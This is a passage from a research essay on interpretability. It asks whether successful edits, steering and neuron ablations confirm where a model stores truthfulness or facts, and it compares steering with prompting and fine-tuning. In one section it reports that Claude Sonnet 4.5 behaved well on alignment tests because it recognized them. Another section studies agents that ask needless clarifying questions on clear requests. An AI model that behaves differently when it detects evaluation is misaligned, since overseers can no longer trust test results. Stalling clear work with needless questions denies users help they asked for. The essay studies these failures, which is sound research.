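$$r' = r + Wo + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h.$$

Here $b_h$ replaces the direction $\theta_h$, and $\langle a, o\rangle$ replaces the fixed strength $\alpha$. Training chooses both $a$ and $b$, so the edit no longer depends on whether an average happens to point in a useful direction.

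For training, Wang and Veitch arranged the TruthfulQA answers into 6,560 pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. They minimized

$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The logarithm measures how far the edit has raised the true answer relative to the false one. Training pulls it towards the target $1/2\tau$ and penalizes overshooting, which keeps the edit from distorting the model more than it needs to. Wang and Veitch used values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the edit aims to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by a factor between about 2.7 and 148.

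They first let the edit use every head in every layer. This did far better than the original steering, and they treated it as the best result that could be expected. They call this tuning the entire model, although it changes only the matrices through which the heads write. An optimized edit confined to the 16 chosen heads did about as well. If the experiment had stopped there, this would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness resides in those heads.

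Then they optimized edits for the random heads that had failed before. These edits often worked as well as those to the chosen heads, and so about as well as tuning the whole model. The large difference in the first comparison had come from the quality of the edits.

Because 16 heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Edits to five of them were as effective as tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion holds throughout the model, roughly 210 of its 1,024 heads would work as well, though a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430.

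This rules out the idea that an edit can reveal a single privileged location for truthfulness. Some locations still work better than others, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short. If a researcher names one head in advance and an optimized edit there succeeds completely, the success multiplies the odds of the explanation by at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, because an edit to a randomly chosen head would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. A reader who gave the explanation a 50 per cent chance would then give it at most 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent in the invented Sydney case. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" of location, which seems right for sets of 16 heads but somewhat too strong for single heads.

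The single-head edits were also less local than their name suggests. Wang and Veitch restricted $b$ to the chosen head but not $a$, so each edit could write through only one head, but its strength could depend on all 32 heads in the layer. A stricter version would restrict both $a$ and $b$ to the chosen head. The result comes from one model, one behaviour and one way of choosing heads, and Wang and Veitch acknowledge that, on the narrowest reading, it shows only that this particular repair did not localize truthfulness.

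### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

Researchers had already run into the same problem with facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. The last run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one state to its saved value. The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" that comes back:

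$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

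They then tested the proposal with a repair tool called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a *key* vector $k$ stands for the subject and the product $Wk$ is the *value*, what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher takes the subject's key $k_*$ from the model's own activity and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is

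$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the new entry is in the table. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other entries small. Meng and colleagues wrote that inserting a fact this way, so that it persisted under rephrasing and did not affect other subjects, "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

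A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether edits work better where tracing puts the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, and edited each one at nine different layers. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

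$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, ROME's default, and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were very slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8.

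Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since tracing has little variation left to predict when almost every edit outside the last layer succeeds. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with scores for rephrased questions and for neighbouring subjects. They also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. It did best when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, which is almost the same as tracing itself.

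The later truthfulness experiment helps explain why edits succeed at so many layers. ROME, too, fits its edit to the location, optimizing $v_*$ for whichever layer the researcher picks. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override information that builds up across many others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) supports this explanation, because in its experiments the original answers remained decodable from attention heads in ROME-edited models, even though the models now gave the new answers.

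Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so they would have expected edits to work at several layers. The success of edits at layers 1 and 25 is harder to reconcile with their account, as is the finding that the strength of tracing at a layer barely predicts whether an edit there will work.

Newer studies suggest that tracing is more useful for choosing a general region than for finding an individual fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Edits again worked across a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the layers tracing had picked out but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success directly. Position in the text had a clearer effect, with success highest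 at the last token of the subject and falling sharply after it. Hase and colleagues likewise credit tracing with identifying that token.

The layer to which a single fact is traced can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Three prompts are only an illustration, but they count against the claim that the fact is stored in one layer. The difficulty extends beyond facts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared ordinary training with training restricted to the parts that localization methods had selected, and concluded that those methods had frozen parts the model needed in order to adapt.

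### A handle on the output or the model's own variable

The same doubt applies to steering in general. Joshi and colleagues base their distinction between a control handle and a concept the model computes with on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder places questions about correlation lowest, then questions about the effects of an intervention, then questions about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence that answers a question at one level doesn't settle questions at a higher level. If a model refuses more requests as a researcher adds more of a vector $v$ to its state, that shows the effect of an intervention, but not whether the model itself uses $v$ to determine whether to refuse. The vector may mix several concepts, or change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

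A steering vector can work simply because it promotes the right words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked well where a concept's direction aligned with the model's output vocabulary. Steering had no effect in layers where the concept was present but not aligned in this way. A steering success may therefore be better evidence that a vector directly promotes certain words than that the model computes with the concept.

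Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out a steering vector even in principle. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output scores is approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

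$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v + v_0$ steers just as well as $v$. A researcher who sees only the output cannot tell which of the two the model uses.

The algebra is sound, but because both vectors contain the same effective part, it shows only that a successful vector may carry irrelevant material. It leaves open whether quite different vectors would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment added random directions of length one to their steering vectors and found little change in behaviour, but such a small addition might have done little anyway. A more interesting test compared vectors they had extracted by two different methods. These often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), yet the resulting behaviour differed only slightly. That would be striking only if both vectors changed the model's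 behaviour a lot, since two vectors that had little effect would also produce similar behaviour.

A better test is to check how the model uses the edited value in its next step. For example, a model might keep track of whether a light is on. The light is on, a researcher changes the model's internal state to "off", and the next instruction is to flip the switch. If the researcher has changed the model's record of the light, the model should now report "on", because flipping the switch turns an unlit light on. If the edit merely pushes the model towards saying "off", the model will say "off" regardless of the instruction.

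Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a more elaborate version of this test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal representation of that part, left the written text unchanged, and looked at the next state the model computed. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the move, the answer changed accordingly. The intervention showed that the researchers had found a value the model computes with.

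Ordinary steering did much worse on similar checks. On the same task, Shih and colleagues built a *function vector*, a common type of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected heads on correct examples. It produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the 80 per cent for the direct edit. But at most 13.4 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the state that held the model's record.

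They also tested function vectors on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating from English to Spanish. They gave each model a prompt with scrambled examples, then tried to restore the right behaviour. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural difference between a scrambled and a correct prompt in one model, and 26 times in the other. A vector of natural size did almost nothing. Copying in the model's own state from a correct prompt at the same layer also did little, with less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones.

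So these vectors do not work by recreating the model's normal state at that point. They might still trigger the normal process later, or the normal state might be spread over several tokens, in which case copying one token's state would not be enough. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings because steering was strong there, so their results don't show how often this happens. Even so, a vector 77 times the natural size is very different from anything the model produces by itself.

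### How well the replies hold up

The most serious reply to Wang and Veitch is that an optimized edit doesn't test an explanation. Training on thousands of pairs of true and false answers may have taught the random heads something new. Their success would then show how easily a network learns, but not how it produced its answers before the edit.

This reply is correct that a trained edit at a random head does not prove that truthfulness was never in the chosen heads. But if training can install the behaviour almost anywhere, then installing it at the predicted place is no evidence for the prediction either. Anyone who uses this reply to defend an explanation cannot also cite trained edits as support for it.

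Defenders can still rely on repairs that leave less freedom in choosing the edit. None of the three repairs in the previous section involved searching for the edit that worked best, apart from the optional retraining step in SHIFT. Yona and colleagues held a neuron at a value recorded from the same prompt, and Marks and colleagues set features to zero. Neither method leaves much room for training a wrongly chosen part to fix the failure. The truthfulness experiment therefore counts most heavily against steering with fitted directions and against weight editing. The colour task falls in between, since Merullo and colleagues trained nothing but did use the answers.

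The original steering method involved no such training, and it did work better at the chosen heads than at random ones. The random heads may well have had poor directions because they don't distinguish true answers from false ones, as a defender could argue. But the probes had already shown which heads make this distinction, so the failed steering largely repeats the probe results, and it can't show that only those heads influence the model's output.

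Another reply is that several places may each matter. Models contain backups, and a behaviour might depend on many heads at once, so finding a second good site need not make the first one wrong. This is enough to support the modest claim that the chosen heads are among those that contribute, but not the claim that usually interests people, that those heads are necessary or at least special. Someone who hopes to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs the stronger claim to be true, but changes elsewhere can alter the behaviour just as much. Wang and Veitch say they see no useful sense of localization in which the chosen location is only as good as a random one, and that seems right for sets of 16 heads.

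For facts, Hase and colleagues offer the defenders a different reply. Tracing is meant to find where a model carries a piece of information, which need not be the best place to change what the model says. Tracing may therefore be right about where the fact is even though edits succeed elsewhere. This also seems correct, but it separates the explanation from the repair that was supposed to confirm it. Hase and colleagues themselves conclude that if the two places can differ, a successful edit adds no further evidence about where the fact is.

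With optimized edits, the chosen heads still did better than random heads only on multiple-choice scores, and only slightly. These scores compare the probabilities that the model gives to answers written in advance. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence. The advantage was smaller than under the original steering, and it made no difference to the answers the model produced. It is weak support for the original claim, though the comparison is worth repeating with more heads and models.

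Experiments in which the site did matter support the defenders better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) replaced the neurons that its method had located with random ones and left the rest of the editing procedure unchanged. Edits then succeeded less often, and the new facts carried over less well to related questions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that the layers and words with larger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. These results show that critics can't assume edits work equally well at any site. A small group of neurons offers less room for an edit than a whole layer, which may be why the choice of site mattered more in the first study than it did for Hase and colleagues.

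Which layers are better to edit also depends on the measure. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits in the last three layers of Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, with edits in layers chosen by causal tracing. The edits took hold almost equally often, 94.77 per cent of the time in the last three layers and 95.22 per cent in the traced layers. The traced layers scored higher on a harder test of whether the change generalized to fine details, 75.01 against 70.90, but slightly worse on the matching test of whether the edit left other details alone, 17.43 against 19.83.

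## The view that a repair should be judged by its results alone

Someone who wants to understand a model cares whether an edit shows where a behaviour resides, but a company whose model misbehaves may only want the misbehaviour to stop. For that purpose, a fix is worth having if it works, lasts and does little harm, and an explanation is useful only if it leads to better fixes than simpler methods do.

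Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out this view at length. Neel Nanda's team published it in late 2025, after moving away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which still seemed far out of reach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing research on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks that researchers can attempt on today's models and that stand in for a larger safety goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and designs new ones only if those fail. It would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps on proxy tasks.

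The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to zero, but only because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector from the model's state, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple vector. The team concludes that the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model and did not need to understand more.

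That conclusion seems too strong. The steering repaired a test and left the model as it was. The 8 per cent rate is hard to interpret because the model may have been hiding this misbehaviour, or the steering may have caused it by disturbing the model. Google DeepMind itself calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The rate alone can't show which happened, so even this example depends on a claim about what the vector does inside the model.

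The team's experience with SAEs is a better argument for its view. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct a model's internal state, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. The team learned more from testing whether classifiers built on interpretable SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, as it had predicted, and found that they mostly did not.

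Orgad and colleagues want similar comparisons, in addition to the tests of faithfulness and generality described earlier. They object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. If steering with SAE features makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, they would ask whether a well-chosen prompt or a little fine-tuning also does. They concede that many lines of interpretability research don't yet have decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

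### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale. They used two layers in each of two open Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from automatically generated labels for SAE features. The task was to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

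Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The steering methods used the examples to find a direction, and the fine-tuning methods trained on the half that contained the concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to place before the user's request. For the SAE method, Wu and colleagues steered with the feature labeled with the concept.

A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

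$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent and relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 1.5, while the same answer without the concept scores 0. This stops a method from winning by filling the text with bridges and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

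| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | internal states, by a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | all weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights, by a trained low-rank change | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | internal states, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | internal states, along one averaged direction | 0.239 |
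| SAE feature | internal states, along one feature | 0.165 |
| Probe | internal states, along the probe's weights | 0.098 |

The bottom row supports the critics' distinction between information that is present and information the model uses. Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept, scoring 0.940 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering along their weights hardly worked. Similarly, choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept made steering slightly worse.

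Prompting did best (top row) and is also the easiest method to use, so it would seem the obvious choice for someone interested only in results. But *AxBench* tests whether a method can add a topic to a model's answers, which is different from correcting an error. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) add in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting is an almost unfair baseline on this task, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Developers are more likely to look for other repairs when a failure persists despite instructions, and *AxBench* contains no such failures.

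The SAE score may also reflect bad labels as much as bad features. If a feature labelled "bridges" actually promotes something else, using it to steer toward bridges will fail, even if it steers well toward that other thing. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels were often shallow. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) discarded features that did little to promote the words associated with them, and steering with the remaining features worked better than steering with random sets of the same size.

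Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts. They matched each SAE feature to the tag whose posts it picked out best. With these labels, SAE steering on posts from several of the websites came close to the LoRA score. The researchers kept only the best matches, so this is a favourable case for SAEs. Prompting still did better overall, partly because it also improved with the simpler labels. The result does support a link between explanation and control, because features chosen almost entirely for what they respond to also produced the matching topic.

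Several newer methods have overtaken prompting on parts of *AxBench*, and one of them did so by copying it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's internal states with and without an instruction in the prompt, while it processed the same response. The instruction changed the state strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the current state $x$:

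$$x' = x + \alpha \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)\, z,$$

where $z$ is the steering direction and training chooses $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the steered states resemble the prompted ones. Applied at every layer, this scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.075. The improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

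This is a modest success for explanation by the pragmatic view's own standard, because a finding about how prompts act inside the model led to a better method. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that steering and prompting work well together. On a test of formatting instructions, four models scored between 61.8 and 85.7 per cent with prompting alone. Adding single-layer steering raised the scores to between 83.2 and 93.1 per cent but made some models' text less coherent.

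Whether prompting or steering works better also depends on the task. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested a way to remove irrelevant differences, such as topic or writing style, from a steering vector. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompting still scored higher on *AxBench*, 1.03 to 0.84. On TruthfulQA, though, steering scored 92.2 and prompting scored 71.9, below the unmodified model's 79.5. The comparison was not quite even, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each concept but used a short, simple instruction as the prompt.

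Side effects change the ranking again. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 23 methods on both Gemma models and also measured general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). No steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more overall harm. In the larger model, the all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. Steering can still be useful to someone who needs a strong effect and can accept the damage, because its strength is adjustable.

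So prompting is still the best method for adding a topic when side effects are counted. These models are all small, and most are from 2024. In the original *AxBench* results, prompting improved much more than steering did from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, so it may be an even stronger baseline in current frontier models.

### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, applied the pragmatic standard to an actual failure. They built a simple agent that receives a one-line request and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. If a user tells it to ship the draft addressed to Sam and the list contains only one such draft, the agent should act. Instead, four of the five model families they studied asked a question in 84 to 90 per cent of such cases. The fifth, Microsoft's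 Phi-4, did so in about 36 per cent. They chose these five from 13 candidates because the study needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when a request was clear.

Every clear request had an ambiguous counterpart with the same wording but different items, so the wording alone did not show whether a question was needed. In place of a human supervisor, a rule-based system marked each needless question and supplied the right action. Human annotators agreed closely with its decisions.

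Zavattari and colleagues used these verdicts to train a probe that predicted, from the model's state just before it replied, whether it would ask. They then changed the state along the probe's direction $d$:

$$x' = x + (t - d\cdot x)\,d,$$

which sets the position along $d$ to a target $t$ and leaves everything else alone. In the mild version, $t$ was the average position in cases where the model acted. The strong version went past that average by the full distance between the asking and acting averages. They chose the layer and strength on training cases, then tested once on new ones.

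| Model | Questions turned into actions, strong version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% |

Random directions changed at most 1 of 74 cases in any model at any layer. But Zavattari and colleagues ran them only with the mild recipe, which hardly moves the state along a random direction because asking and acting cases have almost the same average there. Comparing the strong version with these results therefore makes it look better than it should. In the fair comparison, which uses the mild recipe for both, the learned direction still did better than random directions in every family but usually changed only 12 to 20 per cent of cases.

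As another control, Zavattari and colleagues computed a "style" direction from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. In Gemma, the mild version of this direction changed all 76 test cases, while the probe's direction changed only nine. In an SAE analysis of the same model, most of the features that changed any decisions also shifted this style, and the labels of some referred to the words that open a reply. At least in Gemma, the probe may therefore have found a way to change how the reply begins rather than the place where the model determines whether to ask.

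The team also trained a second probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four model families, the model's state represented the request as clear even when the model went on to ask a question. Zavattari and colleagues changed this representation in two families, which had almost no effect on whether the model asked. A developer who tried to stop the questions by making these models better at recognizing ambiguity would therefore probably be improving a part that already worked. In Phi-4, the state was closer to "ambiguous" when the model asked needless questions, so better recognition might help there, though nobody has tried it.

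This difference between what the model represents and what it does made a selective repair possible. The researchers steered Qwen only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs with 200 new cases each, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The model lost only two to four of its roughly 93 necessary questions per run, but it also acted on two to four more ambiguous requests in each run, a mistake that may matter more than a needless question. Based on the ratings of an annotator who did not know which cases had been steered, the need for intervention fell by 81 per cent, close to the automatic overseer's 87 per cent on the same sample.

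Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem worse. The overseer, which watched only some of the cases, had to intervene 80, 66 and 82 times, up from 67, 65 and 72. *AxBench* is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because the model does not respond properly to the instruction. But this test used one instruction on a small model, and a better-written prompt might have worked.

Steering has to run every time the model does, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to train the correction into the weights. One version used ordinary imitation training to adjust all layers, with the overseer's corrections and the model's own good replies as data. The other used the same data but adjusted only the layers around where steering had worked. To pass, a trained model had to halve both the interventions and the overseer's total workload, still ask nearly all the necessary questions,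 and lose almost none of its general ability. They set these thresholds beforehand.

| Model | Training near the steering site | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 runs | failed 3 of 3, losing 11 to 14 necessary questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | failed its only run; never asked again | passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | failed 3 of 3, losing 12 to 15 necessary questions | passed 3 of 3 |
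| Mistral-Nemo-12B | failed 3 of 3, losing 51 to 92 necessary questions | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

Restricting the training was clearly better in one family and clearly worse in three. In Phi-4, the result varied from run to run, while ordinary imitation passed every time. All five families had the steering site, but a developer could not tell from its location where to train. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for editing facts.

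Results on Gemma suggest why restricting training to a few layers can fail. Zavattari and colleagues varied the number of layers they trained. With three layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With eight to twelve, it learned them, but only as the crude rule "never ask". It learned to keep asking when a request was ambiguous only when they trained 18 of its 26 layers.

They also tried to predict which kind of training would win. Their first rule was that restricted training works when the asking direction overlaps little with the style direction, as in Qwen (a cosine of 0.12) but not in Gemma (0.52). OLMo-3 had even less overlap (0.07), yet restricted training failed there. That failure led them to a second rule, that restricted training loses necessary questions when the steering site is near the middle of the network. Both rules correctly predicted failure in Mistral-Nemo. The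 rules made different predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong in its first run.

Because the team had written the predictions down in advance, it could not adjust them afterwards, and it did not try a third rule. However, the first Phi-4 run was weak grounds for rejecting the second rule, because results varied so much between runs that any single run gave little evidence about either rule. In the next run, restricted training lost too many necessary questions, as the second rule had predicted, and in the last run it passed every test, as the first rule had predicted.

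The study began with a different failure, in which the agent asked a reasonable question, received an answer and asked again. This happened in 45 to 67 per cent of cases across three models. Before looking for the cause inside the models, Zavattari and colleagues checked the surrounding software and found that it did not show the agent its earlier question. When they added the question, the failure disappeared in both models they tested. A change to the weights might also have stopped the repetition, and anyone judging by the result alone would have counted it as a successful repair of the model. Imitation training later brought the behaviour back in 9 to 15 per cent of Qwen's cases, even though the agent could now see its question.

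### Whether a fix can be trusted in new conditions

Some critics think judging work by its results will leave the field with little understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to beat baselines that don't carry the same overhead, so the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objected that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. This disagreement is mainly about which research to support, and resolving it either way wouldn't change what a particular repair is worth.

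A more direct objection is that a fix without a true explanation may fail in untested conditions. Suppose a developer repairs the Sydney error by making the word "Sydney" less likely whenever a question mentions Australia. The new repair could pass the same checks as the original, but the model would probably get Australia's largest city wrong. Someone who knew how the fix worked would think of that question at once, while a large random test might never include it.

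The pragmatic reply is to test the fix in those conditions. Google DeepMind advises researchers to ask regularly what would happen on a different distribution of inputs, and Yang and colleagues did this for steering. They chose each method's strength using English prompts, then kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured how much of the improvement survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{average improvement in the other languages}}{\text{improvement in English}}.$$

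The concept often came through about as strongly in the new languages, but side effects tended to get worse, with answers becoming less relevant and less fluent. A developer who checked only whether the fix still worked would have missed the damage. The objection is therefore partly right about steering, but finding this out required a test and no explanation.

Explanations have not been reliable guides to new conditions so far, either. Interpretable features did not make classifiers generalize better, and both rules for choosing where to train failed on new models. In the Sydney case, the explanation helps the developer decide what to test, but the developer would still have to run the test.

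Researchers can directly test a repair only under conditions they can create. Google DeepMind wants methods that will work on future, more capable models, and acknowledges that today's tasks are imperfect substitutes. Sonnet 4.5 presents a harder problem because it behaved differently when it recognized a test. If a developer judges a repair to such a model only by test results, the repair may seem to work because the model recognizes the tests, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Anthropic's researchers found the hidden misbehaviour by intervening inside the model.

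## Whether two different explanations can pass the same test: the 9.8 and 9.11 error

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Researchers have since explained this error in several ways, often in the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the explanations give different causes, and a repair based on each one worked. If a working repair confirms an explanation, both explanations should be right, so the case shows how strongly a working repair supports the explanation behind it.

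The error looks like the result of comparing the parts after the decimal point as whole numbers, since 11 is larger than 8. This is the right way to order Bible verses, dates and software versions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also receives "11" as a single unit, because its tokenizer has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization, with the model comparing only the final tokens. But the tokens are the same when the model gets the question right, so tokenization alone can't explain the error.

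### Switching off neurons linked to Bible verses

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, launched in October 2024 with a set of tools for examining models. One of them, Monitor, shows users which neurons contributed to an answer and lets them switch those neurons off. It relies on written descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced these descriptions automatically in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and had a language model propose 25 descriptions. A second model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and they kept the description that predicted best. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activity, slightly higher than the 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

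To find the neurons behind a particular answer, a tool like this needs an estimate of each neuron's contribution, known as its attribution. A common estimate is

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ is the model's score for the answer. This is roughly how much the score would fall if the neuron were silent.

For the 9.8 and 9.11 question, Monitor identified neurons described as responding to Bible verses and to the September 11 attacks. Transluce's researchers proposed that these neurons make the model read the decimals as dates or as chapter and verse, so that 9.11 comes after 9.8. To test this, they switched off neurons in groups of 500, about 0.1 per cent of the total, and had the model make 1,280 comparisons.

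| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random groups of 500 | 54–57% |
| Bible neurons | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% in the results table, 77% in the text |

With 1,280 independent comparisons, chance alone would often move a score by a point or two, so the random groups had no clear effect. Switching off the Bible neurons clearly had an effect, removing almost half of the errors. The researchers set these neurons to zero rather than training an edit, so the intervention can't have taught the model to compare decimals.

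The result is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the error, but weaker evidence about what they contribute. Transluce's researchers offered two other explanations. Suppressing any distracting activity might help the model, whatever that activity is about. Or the neurons might have several functions besides responding to Bible verses.

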